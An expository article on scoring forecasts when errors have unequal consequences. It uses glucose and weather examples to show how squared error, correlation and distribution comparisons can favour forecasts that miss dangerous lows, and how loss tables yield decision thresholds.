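# Scoring Forecasts When Errors Have Unequal Consequences: Clinically Weighted Alternatives to Squared Error and Correlation

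## What a forecast score measures, and when errors have unequal consequences

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, such as tomorrow's high temperature, the chance of frost tonight, or a patient's blood glucose in half an hour. Forecast verification compares such statements with what then happened, and a score summarizes the comparison as a number. Weather services use scores to choose between models, and researchers use them to show that a new glucose predictor outperforms an old one. Most common scores depend only on how far the forecast was from the truth. This works when errors of the same size do the same harm, but in medicine and much of weather forecasting they do not. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score while misleading people in the few cases where a mistake does the most harm. Clinically weighted scores are an attempt to correct this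 by weighting errors according to their consequences.

### Scores, baselines and skill

A scorer checks the forecast against an observation, which is usually a measurement with errors of its own. *Forecast verification*, a guide that a working group of the World Meteorological Organization maintains, says that people mostly ignore these errors, and that this is acceptable as long as they are much smaller than the forecast's errors.

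The guide works through ten days of temperature forecasts. On the first day the forecast was 5 °C and the observation −1 °C, an error of 6 degrees; on the other days the errors lay between −4 and +4. The mean of the ten errors is 0.8 °C, so the forecasts were slightly too warm on average. This mean doesn't measure how far off they were, because warm and cold errors cancel. Dropping the signs before averaging gives the mean absolute error, 2.8 °C. Squaring the errors before averaging gives the mean squared error (MSE), 10 °C², and its square root (RMSE) is 3.2 °C. The first day contributes 36 of the 100 °C² in the sum of squared errors.

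Whether 3.2 °C is good depends on the weather. In a settled month anybody could do better, and in a stormy one it might be excellent. So forecasters compare the score with that of a baseline forecast, something simple that needs no expertise. Two are traditional: climatology, which is the long-term average, and persistence, which repeats the last observed value. A skill score places the forecast on a scale between the baseline and perfection:

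skill score = (forecast's score − baseline's score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline's score)

For any measure of error the perfect score is 0, and the formula shrinks to the form that most papers print:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecast gets a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, scored 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. The baseline of repeating yesterday's high missed by 6.62 °F on average. The local weather office's forecasters missed by 2.80 °F, so their skill was 1 − 2.80/6.62, or 0.58. But the office also had computer guidance, and the average of two such products missed by 3.04 °F. With that average as the baseline, the same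 forecasters have a skill of 0.08.

A skill score is hard to interpret without its baseline. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the baseline should be whichever naive method is most accurate. For glucose a few minutes ahead, that is likely to be the current sensor reading carried forward, since glucose seldom changes much in so short a time. A model that beats only the patient's long-run average has shown little skill.

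The short formula also gives misleading results for scores whose perfect value is 1, such as the fraction of yes-or-no forecasts that were right. In the guide's invented year of rain forecasts, the forecaster was right on 304 days of 365, while a baseline of "no rain" every day would have been right on 260. The full formula gives (304 − 260)/(365 − 260), or 0.42. The short one gives −0.17, which wrongly implies that the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

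### Quality is not value

All of this measures how well forecasts match events. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, argued that forecasters and the people they serve often misunderstand each other because "good" has more than one meaning. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happened, and value if the people who use it make better decisions and gain by them. The gain can be money, but it can also be lives saved, as Primo (2016) noted in *User Oriented Verification*, a talk from the German weather service. Palmer and Richardson (2014) open *Decisions, decisions…!* by quoting Murphy's statement that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing what users decide.

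A forecast can have high quality but little value, or the reverse. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is correct nearly every time but almost useless, because nobody there was planning for rain. A skill score handles this case well enough, because climatology gives the same forecast and the skill is therefore about zero.

It deals much less well with the other example in *Forecast verification*. A detailed weather model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region. Thunderstorms do break out there, but not at the spots on the model's map. A scorer who checks the map point by point finds a false alarm where the model put each storm and a miss where each storm actually formed. Primo calls this the double penalty, and shows it happening in time as well as in space, when a warning covers the wrong hours. A model that had predicted no storms at all would have made roughly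 half as many errors. Yet a forecaster writing a public bulletin for the region would much rather have the model that saw storms coming. (Someone deciding whether to cover one particular tennis court might not care which model they had.)

Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear and may not even be monotonic. A forecast can therefore improve on a measure of quality and become less valuable, unless the evaluation accounts for the many aspects of quality. Primo gives the extreme case of a system that is always wrong, which can be very useful to someone who knows to do the opposite.

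In the Oklahoma City comparison, the human forecasters improved on the averaged guidance by 0.24 °F, but Brooks and Doswell left open how much that was worth. A few degrees matter a great deal to a driver when rain is coming and the temperature is near freezing, although they assumed most people do not care about a difference that small. A small improvement can also save a power company tens of thousands of dollars when it plans for demand. A table of error sizes does not show these differences because, as they noted, it rests on the assumption that all errors of the same magnitude are the same.

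### Blood glucose

That assumption fails badly for blood glucose, which makes glucose forecasting a good case for studying the alternatives. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose after a meal, so people inject it or wear a pump. They or a device must set the dose based on their current glucose, what they are about to eat and how active they will be. Glucose stays high if the dose is too small and can fall too low if it is too large.

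People with type 1 diabetes measure their glucose by pricking a finger and testing a drop of blood with a meter, typically four to eight times a day, or by wearing a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports every few minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) gives the normal range as 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Below 70 is hypoglycemia and above 180 is hyperglycemia. Low glucose can quickly cause confusion, accidents, seizures or loss of consciousness, and in rare cases death. High glucose does most of its harm over years, to the nerves, kidneys, eyes and arteries, though a very high value with too little insulin can become an emergency. The danger of lows also limits the treatment of highs, since every insulin dose that corrects a high reading risks lowering glucose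 too far.

A forecast of 60 mg/dL when a person's glucose is 40 is off by 20 mg/dL, and so is a forecast of 240 when it is 260. Both have a squared error of 400.

A person whose blood glucose is 60 mg/dL should eat some sugar and check again soon. At 40 mg/dL, they may be too confused to do either and need someone else's help. The American Diabetes Association sets a threshold between these values, at 54 mg/dL, below which the brain starts to run short of glucose. Hospitals use similar thresholds. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (2026) lists the limits at which 73 hospitals have staff call a physician about an adult's low glucose. By its counts, a reading of 40 would prompt a call in at least 55 of them, and a reading of 60 in at most seven.

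At either 240 or 260 mg/dL, the person's glucose is high and they take correction insulin. If one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, the error changes the dose by only 0.4 units. The error also crosses the border between mild and moderate hyperglycemia, which Khadem and colleagues put at 250, but crossing a border doesn't by itself make an error serious. The error at the bottom of the range is more serious because it can hide an emergency.

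### Measuring a value and forecasting one

Clinicians recognized that errors in glucose values have unequal consequences long before anyone forecast glucose with machine learning, and they built tools to account for this. The best known are error grids, charts that compare reported values with reference values and are divided into zones of clinical risk. But most of these tools were made for meters, which measure current glucose rather than predict future glucose. A laboratory can check a meter's reading by analyzing blood drawn at the same moment, and any disagreement is mostly due to meter error.

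Between the forecast and the observation, the person may eat, exercise or inject insulin. They may also act on the forecast. For example, someone warned of low glucose may drink juice and prevent it, making the forecast wrong. This feedback is absent from most studies, because they test models on old recordings of people who had not seen the forecasts. Khadem and colleagues list it among the reasons why those tests may overestimate performance in practice.

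Researchers have nonetheless used tools designed for glucose meters to score forecasts. *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the limits from an international standard for glucose monitoring devices to predictions an hour ahead. The standard requires 95% of readings to fall within 15 mg/dL of the reference when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% otherwise. *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark, scores forecasts at every five-minute step up to 60 minutes, with 30 minutes as the main horizon, and reports an error grid alongside RMSE and the average percentage error.

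Using an error grid designed for glucose meters to score forecasts is reasonable, since a wrong number can lead to the same wrong dose whether it came from a meter or a model. But the results should be read differently, because forecast errors grow with the horizon. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* (2020) scored about 6.9 million forecasts for 500 users on the Parkes error grid. The share in the best zone was 96% at 15 minutes, 87% at 30 and 71% at 60. Although 71% would be poor for a meter, it may be decent for a forecast made an hour ahead. Scoring a baseline forecast on the same grid would show whether it is.

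In these studies, the "true" glucose is usually a later CGM reading. A CGM measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose. For forecasts 60 minutes ahead, the forecast error is probably much larger than the error from this lag. At 15 minutes it may not be, and a model can then score well by predicting the sensor reading, even if it predicts the patient's blood glucose less accurately.

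Some systems predict whether glucose will go low within some period, either as a yes or no or as a probability, rather than forecasting a glucose level. *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, analyzed the two kinds of study separately, on the grounds that their measures and implications for action are not interchangeable.

### The loss function

Scoring the forecasts in the glucose example requires specifying how much harm each mistake does, which squared error does not do. In decision theory, a loss function gives the harm or cost of taking a given action when a given outcome occurs. Primo illustrates the idea with a citrus farmer who can spray the trees with water to protect them from frost. Each of the four combinations of spraying or not spraying and frost or no frost has its own cost. The cost is highest when frost comes and the farmer has not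 sprayed. Spraying on a mild night wastes only the cost of spraying.

A rough version for a person deciding what to do about their glucose over the next half hour, with words in place of numbers, might look like this:

| Action now | Glucose heading low | Glucose staying in range | Glucose heading high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat sugar | Little harm | A needless rise | Moderate harm: glucose climbs further |
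| Do nothing | Serious harm | None | Moderate harm, mostly slow |
| Inject insulin | Very serious harm: the low deepens | Serious harm: the dose may cause a low | Little harm |

The forecast, which is not itself in the table, matters only because it leads the person to choose one row over another. An error that leaves them in the right row, with about the right dose, does almost no harm, however large it looks. Two errors of the same size, 140 mg/dL, can have very different consequences. If glucose will be 60 and the forecast is 200, the person injects insulin and ends up in the worst cell. If glucose will be 200 and the forecast is 60, they eat sugar when their glucose is already high, which is bad but seldom dangerous in the next hour.

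Once the losses are specified, the best action depends on how likely each outcome is, and the probability at which it changes is called the decision threshold. Primo points out that some users mind false alarms more and others mind misses more, so no single threshold is best for everybody. For example, a parent listening for an alarm at night and an office worker with sugar in the desk drawer could reasonably want different thresholds for the same forecast.

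Filling in the cells is the hard part. Primo asks what saving a life would cost, or what the loss would be from failing to save it, and suggests that where nobody can say, it may be better to choose a tolerable balance of hits and false alarms directly. Whoever chooses that balance still makes a judgment about the losses, even without writing them down.

Unequal losses can be accounted for either in the forecast or in the decision based on it. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event causes such large losses that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified, and warns that scores based on squared errors will heavily penalize such forecasts. The alternative is to report an honest probability, say a 10% chance of fog, and let the airport decide that 10% is enough to act on.

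## What squared error, correlation and distribution measures reward and miss

Most evaluations of forecasts start from squared error, and few start from a table of losses. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarized forecasts by an average error, and 58 of them used squared error. Correlation is another common choice, and some researchers compare the distribution of the forecasts with the distribution of the observations. An example with five invented glucose readings shows that the best forecast can depend on which of these measures is used, and that the only forecast that warns of low glucose can fail to rank first on any of them.

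### Five readings and four forecasts

All values are in mg/dL, and a forecast catches the low if it puts the first reading below 70.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | MSE | Correlation | Low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 60 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 280 | | | |
| Forecast 1 (wrong only at the low value) | 90 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 280 | 180 | 0.991 | Missed |
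| Forecast 2 (wrong only at the high value) | 60 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 320 | 320 | 0.994 | Caught |
| Forecast 3 (50 too high everywhere) | 110 | 160 | 200 | 250 | 330 | 2,500 | 1 | Missed |
| Forecast 4 (order reversed) | 280 | 200 | 150 | 110 | 60 | 22,600 | −0.98 | Missed |

Only Forecast 2 catches the low, but it comes second to Forecast 1 by MSE because an error of 40 counts for more than an error of 30 at any glucose level. With Forecast 1, a person sees 90 and has no reason to eat, although their glucose will be 60. With Forecast 2, a person sees 320 when the truth is 280 and takes too much insulin. If one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL and they are aiming for 120, they take four units and end up at 80, which is below their target but still not a low. Forecast 2 would come first if squared errors at the low reading counted more than 1.8 times as much as those at the high one (1,600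 ÷ 900), and most clinicians would probably accept a much larger ratio.

Correlation ranks the third forecast best, even though it is wrong at every reading and fails to show the low. The reversed forecast is the most dangerous of the four because it shows 280 to someone whose glucose will be 60, which could lead them to inject insulin. MSE and correlation both rank it last, but a comparison of distributions ranks it first, for reasons explained below.

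The problem is usually worse in real records than in this table, where one reading in five is low. Most people's readings are largely in range, so RMSE depends mainly on the errors for those readings.

### Why the mean minimizes squared error

Suppose the coming glucose value is Y, with mean μ, and the forecaster must name a single number x. The error Y − x is the sum of Y − μ and μ − x. When we square this sum and average over the possible outcomes, the cross term drops out, because Y − μ averages zero. This leaves

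expected squared error = variance of Y + (μ − x)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance. The other term is zero when x equals the mean and positive otherwise, so the mean is always the best forecast under MSE.

Suppose a person's glucose in half an hour will be 60 with probability 0.2 and 140 otherwise. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 140 = 124. Its expected squared error is 1,024, compared with 1,280 for a forecast of 140 and 5,120 for a forecast of 60. But the person's glucose will certainly not be 124, and the forecast gives no warning of the possible low. Someone whose glucose is sure to be 124 would get the same forecast, despite having no chance of a low.

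Under squared error the best forecast is the mean, which in this example falls below 70 mg/dL only when the low is more than 87.5% likely. Under mean absolute error it is the median, which switches from 140 to 60 when the low becomes more than 50% likely. Device makers often report the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average error as a percentage of the reference value. Under MARD the switch comes at 30%, because missing by 80 mg/dL is a 133% error when the truth is 60 but only a 57% error when it is 140. The choice of measure therefore determines how probable a low must be before the best single-number forecast shows it, and I doubt that many people who report RMSE intend a threshold of 87.5%.

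Gneiting shows that a mismatch can badly distort a comparison. He simulated a very volatile daily asset price and had three forecasters predict it 100,000 times. A statistician knew the process and always gave the true mean for the next day. An optimist said 5 every day and a pessimist said 0.05 every day. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error (0.96 against the statistician's 0.97) and by far the lowest percentage error. The optimist had the lowest error when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast instead of the outcome.

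The statistician scored worse under those other measures because means are the wrong forecasts for them, not because of any loss of skill. When Gneiting let the statistician tailor the forecasts to each measure, they matched or beat everyone else's. He recommends either telling forecasters the score in advance or asking for a specific quantity and using a consistent scoring function, meaning one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports that quantity. Squared error, for example, is consistent for the mean.

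### Smoothed extremes and the double penalty

Because a mean lies inside the range of outcomes that it averages, forecasts that minimize MSE vary less than the outcomes do. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much less. Scale the outcomes so that their standard deviation is 1, and let the forecasts have the same mean, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the outcomes. Then

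expected MSE = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

For a given positive correlation, MSE is smallest when σ = ρ. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes, MSE is lowest when they vary only 80% as much as the outcomes do. Mayer and Yang (2024), who study solar power forecasts, state in *Potential root mean square error skill score* that forecasts optimized for MSE always vary too little and lack extremely low or high values.

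For glucose, the missing extremes are the dangerous values. The observations in the table have a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of about 76. If a long record had the same mean and spread and followed a normal distribution, 12% of its values would be below 70. The forecasts with the best MSE would be below 70 only 7% of the time at a correlation of 0.8, and only 2% of the time at 0.6. A developer could stretch the forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 back to full spread, so that they showed lows as often as lows occur. Some of the added lows would be false alarms, and the MSE would rise from 0.36 to 0.40 times the variance of the observations, so anyone choosing by MSE would reject the stretched version.

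The double penalty for errors of timing and place also encourages smooth forecasts. Suppose a person's glucose stays at 120 all night except for one half-hour at 60. A model that predicts a dip of the right depth and length, but half an hour too early, makes two errors of 60, for a total squared error of 7,200. A model that predicts 120 all night makes one error of 60, for a total of 3,600. The flat forecast scores better, even though only the early warning would have prompted the person to eat.

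*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI weather models, gives a formula for the size of the penalty. If a forecast correctly predicts a wave of amplitude A but puts it in the wrong place, the mean squared error (MSE) is A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the shift as an angle (a full wavelength is 360°). A forecast that omits the wave has an MSE of A²/2, so it scores better once the shift is more than a sixth of a wavelength. A shift of 50 km hardly matters for a weather pattern that spans thousands of kilometres. For a storm system with a wavelength of 200 km, the same shift is a quarter of a wavelength, and the forecast with the misplaced storm has twice the MSE of a forecast with no storm.

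The double penalty was mostly a nuisance when forecasters used MSE only to check physics-based models, because those models produced realistic storms regardless of score. Developers train AI weather models to minimize MSE, so the models learn to leave out detail whose location they can't predict. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, rivals the best conventional systems on average error. But Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts were noticeably too smooth at scales finer than about 1,250 km, although its grid points are only a quarter of a degree apart. Five days before Hurricane Ian reached Florida in 2022, GraphCast placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak.

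They then changed the training score to separate two kinds of error that MSE combines, having the wrong amount of variation at a given scale and having the variation in the wrong place, so that a model can no longer reduce its penalty for misplacement by flattening the field. About 26 GPU-days of further training brought the effective resolution to about 160 km. The model then predicted the strength of tropical cyclones about as well as its training dataset represents it, and its errors in storm position did not change. This is fairly strong evidence that the training score, rather than a lack of information, caused much of the smoothing. The sharper forecast is still a single guess that shows a plausible storm but not how likely it is, and at long lead times it contained somewhat more fine detail than the real atmosphere.

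The same problem arises when researchers compare finished models. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) complain that the usual headline measures, RMSE and the anomaly correlation, reward AI models for smooth fields. The anomaly correlation compares forecast and observed departures from the long-term average. A model can raise it by dropping detail it cannot place, since misplaced detail acts as noise. The benchmark therefore has separate measures for each hazard. For a heat wave, it checks the daily minimum temperature as well as the maximum, because hot nights prevent people from cooling down and can lead to more deaths.

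### What correlation leaves out

*Forecast verification* lists bias, association and accuracy as separate attributes of a forecast. Murphy showed in 1988 how they fit together. Take the mean of the observations as the baseline forecast, so that the baseline's MSE is the variance of the observations. Let r be the correlation, k the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and b the difference between the two means in units of the observations' standard deviation. Expanding the square gives

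MSE ÷ variance of the observations = 1 + k² − 2rk + b²

and subtracting this from 1 and completing the square gives

MSE skill score = r² − (r − k)² − b²

The squared correlation is the skill the forecasts would have after the best linear correction. The formula subtracts one penalty from it for having the wrong scale and another for being too high or too low on average. climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, includes this score and separately calculates the bias behind each penalty. Economists use a similar split into mean, slope and residual components, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) traces to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969).

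For the five readings the parts are:

| | Squared correlation | Scale penalty | Bias penalty | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 (wrong only at the low value) | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.969 |
| Forecast 2 (wrong only at the high value) | 0.988 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.944 |
| Forecast 3 (50 too high everywhere) | 1.000 | 0 | 0.437 | 0.563 |
| Forecast 4 (order reversed) | 0.952 | 3.903 | 0 | −2.951 |

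The decomposition is a good diagnostic tool. It shows that Forecast 3's only error is a constant offset, so subtracting 50 would make it perfect. It also shows that the reversed forecast carries a lot of information, because squaring the correlation removes the minus sign. Someone who knew to reverse it could use it, as with the always-wrong system that Primo described. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) tests a similar "sign-reversed" forecaster. But for a patient who takes the numbers at face value, the relevant entry is the skill score of −2.951.

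The scale penalty favors smooth forecasts, as MSE itself does, because it vanishes when k equals r, not when k equals 1. This bothered hydrologists, who need models that reproduce floods and dry spells. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) separated correlation, variability and bias for river models. This work led to the Kling-Gupta efficiency, a score that favors forecasts that vary as much as the observations. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) shows that, for a simple linear model, fitting by least squares gives predictions that vary less than the observations, while fitting by the Kling-Gupta score makes the two variances equal but worsens the MSE.

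The decomposition cannot show where the errors fall. Forecast 1 has the smallest total penalty of the four, but its single error causes it to miss a low.

Correlation alone discards both penalties. Mayer and Yang consider this useful for some purposes because it lets them compare methods that different researchers have tuned for different error measures. Among 32,400 versions of a solar power forecast, the version with the best MSE had an RMSE skill score of 36.1%, and the version with the best mean absolute error had 33.7%. After linear recalibration, when skill depends on the forecast only through its correlation, the two would score 36.4% and 36.1%, so nearly all of the gap came from tuning. But Mayer and Yang warn that badly biased forecasts can also score well this way, and they therefore call the result potential skill.

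Medical researchers have often mistaken correlation for agreement. Bland and Altman (1986) objected to this in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Their main example compares two meters for peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Seventeen people used both meters, and the readings had a correlation of 0.94. Yet the two meters could differ by almost 80 litres a minute in either direction, when most readings were between 400 and 650. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use.

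They pointed out that points on any straight line have a perfect correlation, but two methods agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. Correlation also depends on how widely the true values range. In their data it was 0.88 for people with readings below 500 and 0.90 for those above. Both were lower than the correlation for everyone combined, but it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than overall. Glucose ranges very widely in people with diabetes, so a study that includes values from 50 to 350 will tend to report a high correlation even if its forecasts are poor near 70.

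Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences directly. The analyst plots each difference against the average of the two readings and calculates limits of agreement, the mean difference plus or minus two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of the differences. Clinicians then judge whether differences of that size would matter, preferably having decided in advance how large a difference they can accept. For Forecast 1 the limits are about −21 and +33 mg/dL, and for Forecast 2 about −28 and +44. The limits alone therefore still favor the forecast that misses the low. The plot does better, since it shows at once that the one large difference in Forecast 1 sits at the bottom of the range. (Five points are far too few for real limits, and the method assumes that the differences don't change systematically across the range.)

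### Comparing distributions

"Comparing distributions" can mean two different procedures. In one, the analyst pools all the forecasts, pools all the observations, and checks whether the two collections look alike. In the other, each forecast is itself a distribution, and the analyst scores it against the value that occurred.

The Wasserstein distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are two common tools for pooled comparison. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the values in one collection must move to turn it into the other. For the table, it is 6 mg/dL for Forecast 1, 8 for Forecast 2, 50 for Forecast 3 and 0 for the reversed forecast, which contains exactly the observed values. The Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplies the share of observations at each value by the logarithm of that share divided by the share of forecasts there, then adds up the results.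 It is infinite if an observed value never appears among the forecasts, so analysts usually group the values first. With three groups (below 70, 70 to 180, and above 180), the divergence is zero both for Forecast 2, which correctly predicts the low, and for the reversed forecast, which predicts 280 when the observed value is 60.

This happens because pooling discards which forecast belonged to which outcome. Pooled measures are reasonable for checking whether a simulator produces lows about as often as real patients have them, but they can only be a supplement when scoring forecasts.

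Scores for predicted distributions keep each forecast with its own outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review them in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 0 below the observed value y and 1 from there upward. Lower is better for both.

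In the 60-or-140 example, an honest forecaster gives 60 a probability of 0.2, so F(x) is 0.2 between 60 and 140. The CRPS is 0.2² × 80, or 3.2, if the value is 140, and 0.8² × 80, or 51.2, if it is 60. The expected score is 12.8. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so forecasting 140 alone has an expected score of 16 and forecasting 124 alone has one of 25.6. The CRPS improves on MSE here because the forecaster who reports the risk of a low gets the best score, and the patient gets the probability they need to decide whether to eat.

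The weighted interval score, common in epidemic forecasting, evaluates a set of prediction intervals. The penalty grows with the width of each interval and with how far the outcome falls outside it.

All three scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But they do not reflect which direction of error does more harm. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) prove this for the log score and the weighted interval score in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*. They suppose that the outcome has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Two models also issue normal distributions, equal in variance (σ_f²) but centred at μ − a and μ + a. The expected log density is the same for both:

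−ln √(2πσ_f²) − (σ² + a²) ÷ (2σ_f²)

The shift a appears only as a square, so its sign makes no difference. For the interval score, reflecting the outcomes around μ leaves their distribution unchanged and swaps the upper end of one model's interval with the lower end of the other's, so the two models' expected penalties are equal. The same argument works for the CRPS.

Suppose a person's glucose in half an hour has a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 15, which makes the chance of a value below 70 about 25%. One model's forecast is centred at 60 and another's at 100, both with the correct spread. They get the same expected score, but the first gives a 75% chance of a low and the second gives 2%. If eating sugar counts as a loss of 1 and an untreated low as a loss of 10, the person should eat whenever the chance of a low is above 10%. They would therefore eat if they used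 the first model, for a loss of 1, but do nothing if they used the second, for an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Gerlee and colleagues found a related mismatch in real influenza forecasts, where a model's log score had no clear relationship to its value for a decision-maker.

Proper scores are still useful. A forecaster who reported the correct distribution, centred at 80, would beat both models on all three scores and lead the person to the right decision. The symmetry matters for ranking forecasts that are wrong, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Since all real forecasters are imperfect, someone still has to choose a score that suits the use. The proof also depends on the normal distribution. Real glucose outcomes are often skewed, and then equal shifts up and down can get different scores, but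 the difference comes from the shape of the distribution, not from harm.

### When squared error is the right score

MSE is the right score when the harm from an error grows with the square of the error, equally in both directions and at every level of the forecast quantity. Few harms follow this pattern exactly, but many come close for small errors, because when a user can adjust an action smoothly and is already near the best one, the loss usually grows with the square of the distance from it. Choosing a correction dose for a glucose level between 200 and 250 mg/dL may be such a case, but deciding whether to treat a possible low is not, because that choice can't be adjusted smoothly.

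MSE is also right when the user needs the mean, because forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. Murphy and Daan, whom Gneiting quotes, made this point in 1985 about forecasters who are told to forecast the expected value. A power company that adds up forecasts for many towns needs means, since the towns' means add up to the mean of the total, which is generally not true of medians. A doctor interested in a patient's average glucose over three months has a similar need. Squared error can also be read as an average over many users' decision thresholds, so there is some case for using it as a general-purpose score when the users are unknown.

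The penalties for forecast errors are often known. Mayer and Yang mention that China's regional grids apply four different penalty schemes to errors in solar forecasts, so a forecaster who sells to all of them has four different targets.

Standard scores can also make a forecast look less useful than it is. Dorrington's *Beyond skill scores* considers a French energy buyer choosing whether to buy a given day's electricity a month ahead or the day before. For winter temperatures averaged over France, RMSE and CRPS showed no skill beyond day 15, and correlation showed only a little. But in purchases simulated with a deliberately simple model of demand and price, the longer-range forecasts from at least one system added over 30% of the value of a perfect forecast. A generic economic score had also shown no value at that range. It assumed a fixed cost of acting and a fixed loss from not acting,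 whereas the buyer's costs and losses changed daily with the price of electricity.

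## Turning a decision into a score

Dorrington found value in long-range temperature forecasts by starting from an energy buyer's purchases and calculating what the buyer would have paid using each forecast. Anyone who can describe a decision precisely enough can build a score this way.

### Questions to answer first

The scorer needs to know who or what acts on the forecast, what actions are possible, and when they must happen. A person whose CGM warns of low glucose can eat sugar, which works within minutes. An automated pump can only stop delivering insulin, and the insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. The pump therefore needs an earlier warning, and even an excellent 15-minute forecast may come too late.

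Each combination of action and outcome also needs a loss. Descriptions such as "serious harm" are a start, but calculating a score requires numbers. The units don't matter, because doubling every loss doesn't change any decision.

Sometimes decisions compete for a limited resource. If a diabetes nurse has time to call only ten patients today, whether one patient gets a call depends on the forecasts for all the others. Only the order of the risks matters, since the nurse would call the same ten people if every forecast risk were doubled. A natural score is the share of those ten who turn out to have needed the call. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) proved that none of seven common measures for yes-or-no outcomes always ranks models in the same order as this share does.

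If all users have about the same losses, the scorer can calculate the decision threshold and score the forecasts at that threshold. Otherwise, the scorer has to try a range of thresholds.

### From a loss table to a threshold

Take a choice between acting and doing nothing, and count only the loss beyond what the best action would have cost.

| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F (false alarm) |
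| Do nothing | M (miss) | 0 |

If the event has probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has one of pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the probability threshold for acting is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. At a probability of 15%, the expected loss is 0.85 from acting and 1.35 from doing nothing, so the user should act. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from doing nothing, so the user should do nothing.

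In the protect-or-not case, protection costs C whether or not the event occurs, and an event without protection costs L. A false alarm therefore wastes C, and a miss costs L − C more than protection would have. The threshold is C ÷ (C + L − C), which equals the cost-loss ratio C/L. With the earlier losses of 1 for eating sugar and 10 for an untreated low, the threshold is again 10%. Using L instead of L − C for a miss is an easy mistake, and here it gives 1/11 instead of 1/10. The error grows with C/L, and when C is half of L, it lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%.

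Pauker and Kassirer derived thresholds of this kind for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the treatment threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, with B as the loss from a miss and H as the loss from a false alarm.

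Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply it to a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancer. They measure the harm of each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which they put at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumor, and 0 for a benign tumor left alone. The benefit of detection is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

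In their data, where 41% of tumors were cancer, a threshold of 31% gave the fewest wrong classifications. Among 100 such patients, it misclassifies about 14, while the 6% threshold misclassifies about 24. But by the same estimates of harm, the 31% threshold leads to about 4.4 avoidable cases of death or severe illness, compared with 1.8 for the 6% threshold. The lower threshold sends many more people to unnecessary surgery but misses about one cancer instead of five.

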